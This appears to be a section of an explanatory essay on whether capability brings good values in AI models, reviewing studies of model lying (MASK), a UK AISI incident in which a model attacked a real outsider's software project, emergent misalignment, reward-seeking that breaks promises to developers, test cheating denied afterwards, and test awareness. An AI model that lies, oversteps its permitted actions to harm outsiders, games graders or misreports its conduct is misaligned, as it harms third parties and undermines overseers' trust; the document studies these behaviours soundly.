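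Each of the 1,500 cases in MASK concerns a fact that researchers can check. To find out what a model believes, they ask it about the fact three times in neutral terms, with further questions in some cases. They also give it a prompt with a reason to lie, such as a request for a press statement that the truth would undermine. Another model then identifies which version of the fact each answer asserts, and a program compares the results. A statement counts as a lie if it contradicts a belief the model expressed consistently, but refusing or dodging the question does not. People who labelled 150 examples by hand agreed with the automatic result 86.4 per cent of the time.

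Ren and colleagues tested 30 models, and most lied readily. Among ten leading models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, in 26.6 per cent of cases, and Grok 2 lied most often, in 63.0 per cent. None of the ten was clearly honest in more than 46 per cent of cases, because they often evaded the question when they didn't lie.

Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and -0.60 with honesty. Models trained with more compute tended to be more accurate but also to lie more.

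The second correlation may arise partly because the score counts lies as a share of all cases, including those where the model has no consistent belief and so can't lie. Larger models have consistent beliefs more often. Suppose a small model has a consistent belief in 50 per cent of cases and lies in 60 per cent of those, while a large model has one in 90 per cent and lies in 40 per cent of those. The small model lies in 30 per cent of all cases and the large one in 36 per cent, although the large one is more honest when it has a belief. Larger models may also be better at following instructions, including instructions to mislead. So the result doesn't prove that scale makes models less honest, but if greater capability reliably produced honesty, we would expect some sign of it in models that differed so much in what they knew.

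Differences in later training seem to matter more. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 came from the same base model, but V3 lied in 53.5 per cent of cases and R1 in 42.9 per cent. Ren and colleagues also improved honesty directly. They raised the honesty score of Llama-2-7B, a small model, by 12.2 percentage points by adding an instruction to be honest. They raised the score of the slightly larger Llama-2-13B by 13.1 points by adjusting its internal activity to resemble that of an honest model. Neither method made the model more capable or came close to eliminating lies.

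Models' stated preferences partly predicted their behaviour. Ren and colleagues used the method from *Utility Engineering* to measure how much models valued 20 honest and dishonest acts, such as returning a lost wallet or falsifying a financial report. Models that favoured the honest acts more strongly lied less often. The correlation was about -0.52 when the researchers included cases where a model had no consistent belief, and stronger when they excluded those cases. However, some models could favour the honest acts and still lie often.

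The models could often recognise what they had done, too. After GPT-4o had answered, Ren and colleagues asked it, outside the role it had been playing, whether it had told the truth. Its replies agreed with their labels in 83.6 per cent of the cases where it had clearly lied or been honest. Its lies were evidently not due to an inability to tell lying from honesty.

### Calling an act harmful and doing it anyway

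In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a software project belonging to someone unconnected with the test. The institute had given the model internet access and switched off its usual cyber safeguards. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says the attempt caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

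Mythos 5 had described the project's owner as part of the simulation. If it really believed this, evidence to the contrary should have stopped it from attacking. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by recreating the moment before the attack without an internet connection. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the owner was a real person unconnected to the test, then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

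After about four edits, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to answer that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the limits of the test. Yet when the researchers let it continue the task, it attacked in every run they observed, even after 16 edits. The model could state the morally relevant facts, but this made no measurable difference to what it did.

When the researchers added a section telling Mythos 5 not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. So the model seems to have responded much more to this instruction than to evidence that someone would get hurt. People have to foresee and forbid each harmful act by a model with this weakness, and even then it sometimes disobeys.

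One explanation is that the model had the knowledge but used it only when asked. In the runs where models attacked, they explicitly considered real-world harm between 11 and 57 per cent of the time, depending on the model. People can also neglect what they know. The participants in Hsee's joke experiment stopped earning too many jokes once someone made them think about how many they wanted. A useful test would be to see whether asking a model about harm immediately before it acts has a similar effect. If it attacked anyway, the problem would be more than inattention.

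Some of the models' reasoning seems biased towards concluding that the project's owner was not a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 clearly invalid reasons that models gave for this conclusion. For example, Mythos 5 inferred from a file of instructions for AI coding assistants that the owner must be an AI, although human programmers use such files too. All the invalid reasons favoured the conclusion that the owner was simulated, whereas random mistakes should sometimes have favoured the opposite conclusion. Mythos 5 also made more of these mistakes than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability is an unlikely explanation.

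Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and think it probably served the goal of finishing the task. It resembles the reasoning of a smoker who finds fault with evidence about second-hand smoke, and it fits Stanovich and West's finding that cleverer students were hardly less biased about their own habits. The comparison is limited because nobody has established that Mythos 5 has anything like a smoker's wish to be innocent. Training that rewards completed tasks could produce the same one-sided reasoning without such a wish.

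Six of the seven models in this experiment, including Mythos 5, often attacked after saying, when asked, that an attack would cause real harm. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5. The results again depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the owner was real, they found a clear gap between what the models said and what they did in just three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

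A model's account of its own past behaviour can also be unreliable. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in another of the institute's tests cheated on cyber tasks and that most would not admit it when asked.

But models don't misbehave at every opportunity. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found no confirmed case of research sabotage in four frontier models. The security tests gave models a hard task and an improper way to finish it, and this combination may bring out a weakness that other settings don't.

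### Training that changes a model's ends

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that a small amount of extra training could make a capable model behave much worse without making it less capable. If good values came with capability, this should have been hard. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security flaws and did not warn the user. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to about 20 per cent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

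Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. It did not appear when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a good reason, such as a class on computer security. The code was the same, so the model must have picked up something from the implied intention to deceive. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI later found that a few hundred harmless examples could largely reverse the effect. The first round of training is unlikely to have removed most of what GPT-4o knew, and so few examples are unlikely to have restored it.

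The GPT-4o experiment shows that a developer can change a model's apparent values a great deal while leaving most of its skill in place. It may be too strong to say that the model acquired new final ends, since it gave ordinary answers most of the time and the questions mainly tested what it would say. Such changes can also be for the better. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to make choices like those of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias, and the change carried over to new situations.

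Training for skill can also change a model's values, even if nobody intends it. In reinforcement learning, the rewards often come from an automatic grader. If the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a model that tries to satisfy the grader behaves like one that tries to do what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) told these two kinds of model apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by making models believe that what the grader rewards differs from what the developers want.

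Researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that aimed to increase capability and included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained both on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other learned that the grader rewards honesty while the leaders prefer finishing tasks. The researchers then gave both copies a programming task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

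| Version of o3 | Broke promise if it believed the grader rewards finishing tasks | Broke promise if it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model that cared only about what OpenAI's leaders wanted would have done the opposite and broken the promise more often when it thought the leaders preferred finished tasks. The late version sided with the grader much more than the early one did.

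The late version also kept its promise 91 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, compared with 76 per cent for the early version. Someone who tested only under that condition would have concluded that more training had made o3 more honest. The same problem could affect any test in which a model believes it is being graded for good behaviour.

Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with choices that have no moral content, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Later versions increasingly sided with the grader against users or OpenAI's leaders on average across 14 sets of coding tasks, though the trend was stronger in some tasks than in others. Results changed comparatively little across versions when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leaders. This makes it less likely that later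 versions had simply become more responsive to whatever the documents said.

When Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. They also cite work in which models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in unrelated situations. A partial remedy, called inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that cheating is allowed, so that cheating no longer goes against what its developers want.

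These experiments don't show whether satisfying the grader had become a final end. A model might seek high scores for their own sake or because low scores would lead developers to change it, just as a man may accumulate money because he loves it or because he is saving for something. The study also tested unfinished versions of o3, so its figures don't describe the model that the public used. Still, the training that made o3 more skilled also made it more willing to break a promise to its developers for the sake of a score, which counts against the hope that making models more capable will at least leave their ends unchanged.

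### Why newer Claude models behave better

Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated security challenges to find out how common attacks like Mythos 5's were. In each challenge, a model that had already failed to solve its task could try attacking an outsider instead. The table lists each company's models from oldest to newest.

| Model | Attempted to complete an attack | Main stated reason for not doing so |
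|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |

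GPT-5.5 never completed an attack, but its stated reasons for stopping were mostly practical obstacles. Its failure to complete one may therefore reflect a lack of skill. Opus 4.8 often reached its text limit before finishing, so a longer test might have produced more attacks.

The rate among OpenAI's models rose from 0 to 32 per cent as they became more capable. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported that Astra did worse than its predecessors. But in 89 per cent of runs Astra said the results it was getting were fabricated, so it may have thought nobody could be hurt. Astra never lied in the vending-machine tests, which is further evidence that good conduct in one setting doesn't guarantee it in another.

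Anthropic's models got much worse and then much better. Mythos 5 shares its underlying model with Fable 5, the most active organiser of cartels in the June vending tests, so the same model misbehaved in two very different tests. Before the incident, Anthropic had reported that its automated assessment found a low level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5, similar to that of Opus 4.8, but in the institute's test Mythos 5 attacked more than seven times as often. A general audit can evidently miss a serious fault that appears only under particular pressures.

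The later improvement can't be due to a loss of skill. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 as having the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models it had released, yet Mythos 5.1 attacked in only 0.3 per cent of runs. Better values are one explanation, but the newer Claude models were also much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that they were in an alignment test (a test of whether they behave as intended). Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 per cent of runs.

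Suppose a model attacks in 60 per cent of runs when it doesn't suspect an alignment test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 2 per cent of runs, it will attack in about 59 per cent of all runs. If it suspects a test in 95 per cent, it will attack in only 3 per cent, even though its values haven't changed. For the attack rate to fall to 0.3 per cent, it would have to suspect a test in 99.5 per cent of runs. That is a very high rate, but we can't rule it out, because a model may suspect a test without saying so in its reasoning.

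XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether training or test awareness explains the improvement. In an earlier investigation, Anthropic found that biased reasoning had decreased across its production models over time. It could not identify a single cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, but it suspects that changes to its reinforcement learning and alignment training explain the decrease. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the lower attack rates to better alignment. The institute's caution seems right, since Anthropic's explanation is a hypothesis and the company would benefit if it were true.

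Training aimed at values is a more likely cause of any real improvement than capability itself. Capability rose at both companies, but attacks fell only at Anthropic. If greater capability brought better ends, GPT-6 Astra should have behaved better than GPT-5.5, and Mythos 5 better than Opus 4.8. Opus 5.5's uneven improvement in the vending tests also fits this explanation, since training can target one kind of misconduct and miss another. Greater capability may have contributed to the apparent improvement by making models better at recognising tests.

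A more capable model may not be safer even if its values are better. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of part of Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, the company called the model the best-aligned it had released and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Both can be true if a model misbehaves less often but does more harm when it does. Suppose an older model does something harmful in one task out of 1,000 and causes $100 of damage each time, while a newer one does so in one task out of 5,000 but causes $10,000 of damage. The newer model's average damage per task is $2, compared with 10 cents for the older one. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because incidents had made it less certain how its models would behave.
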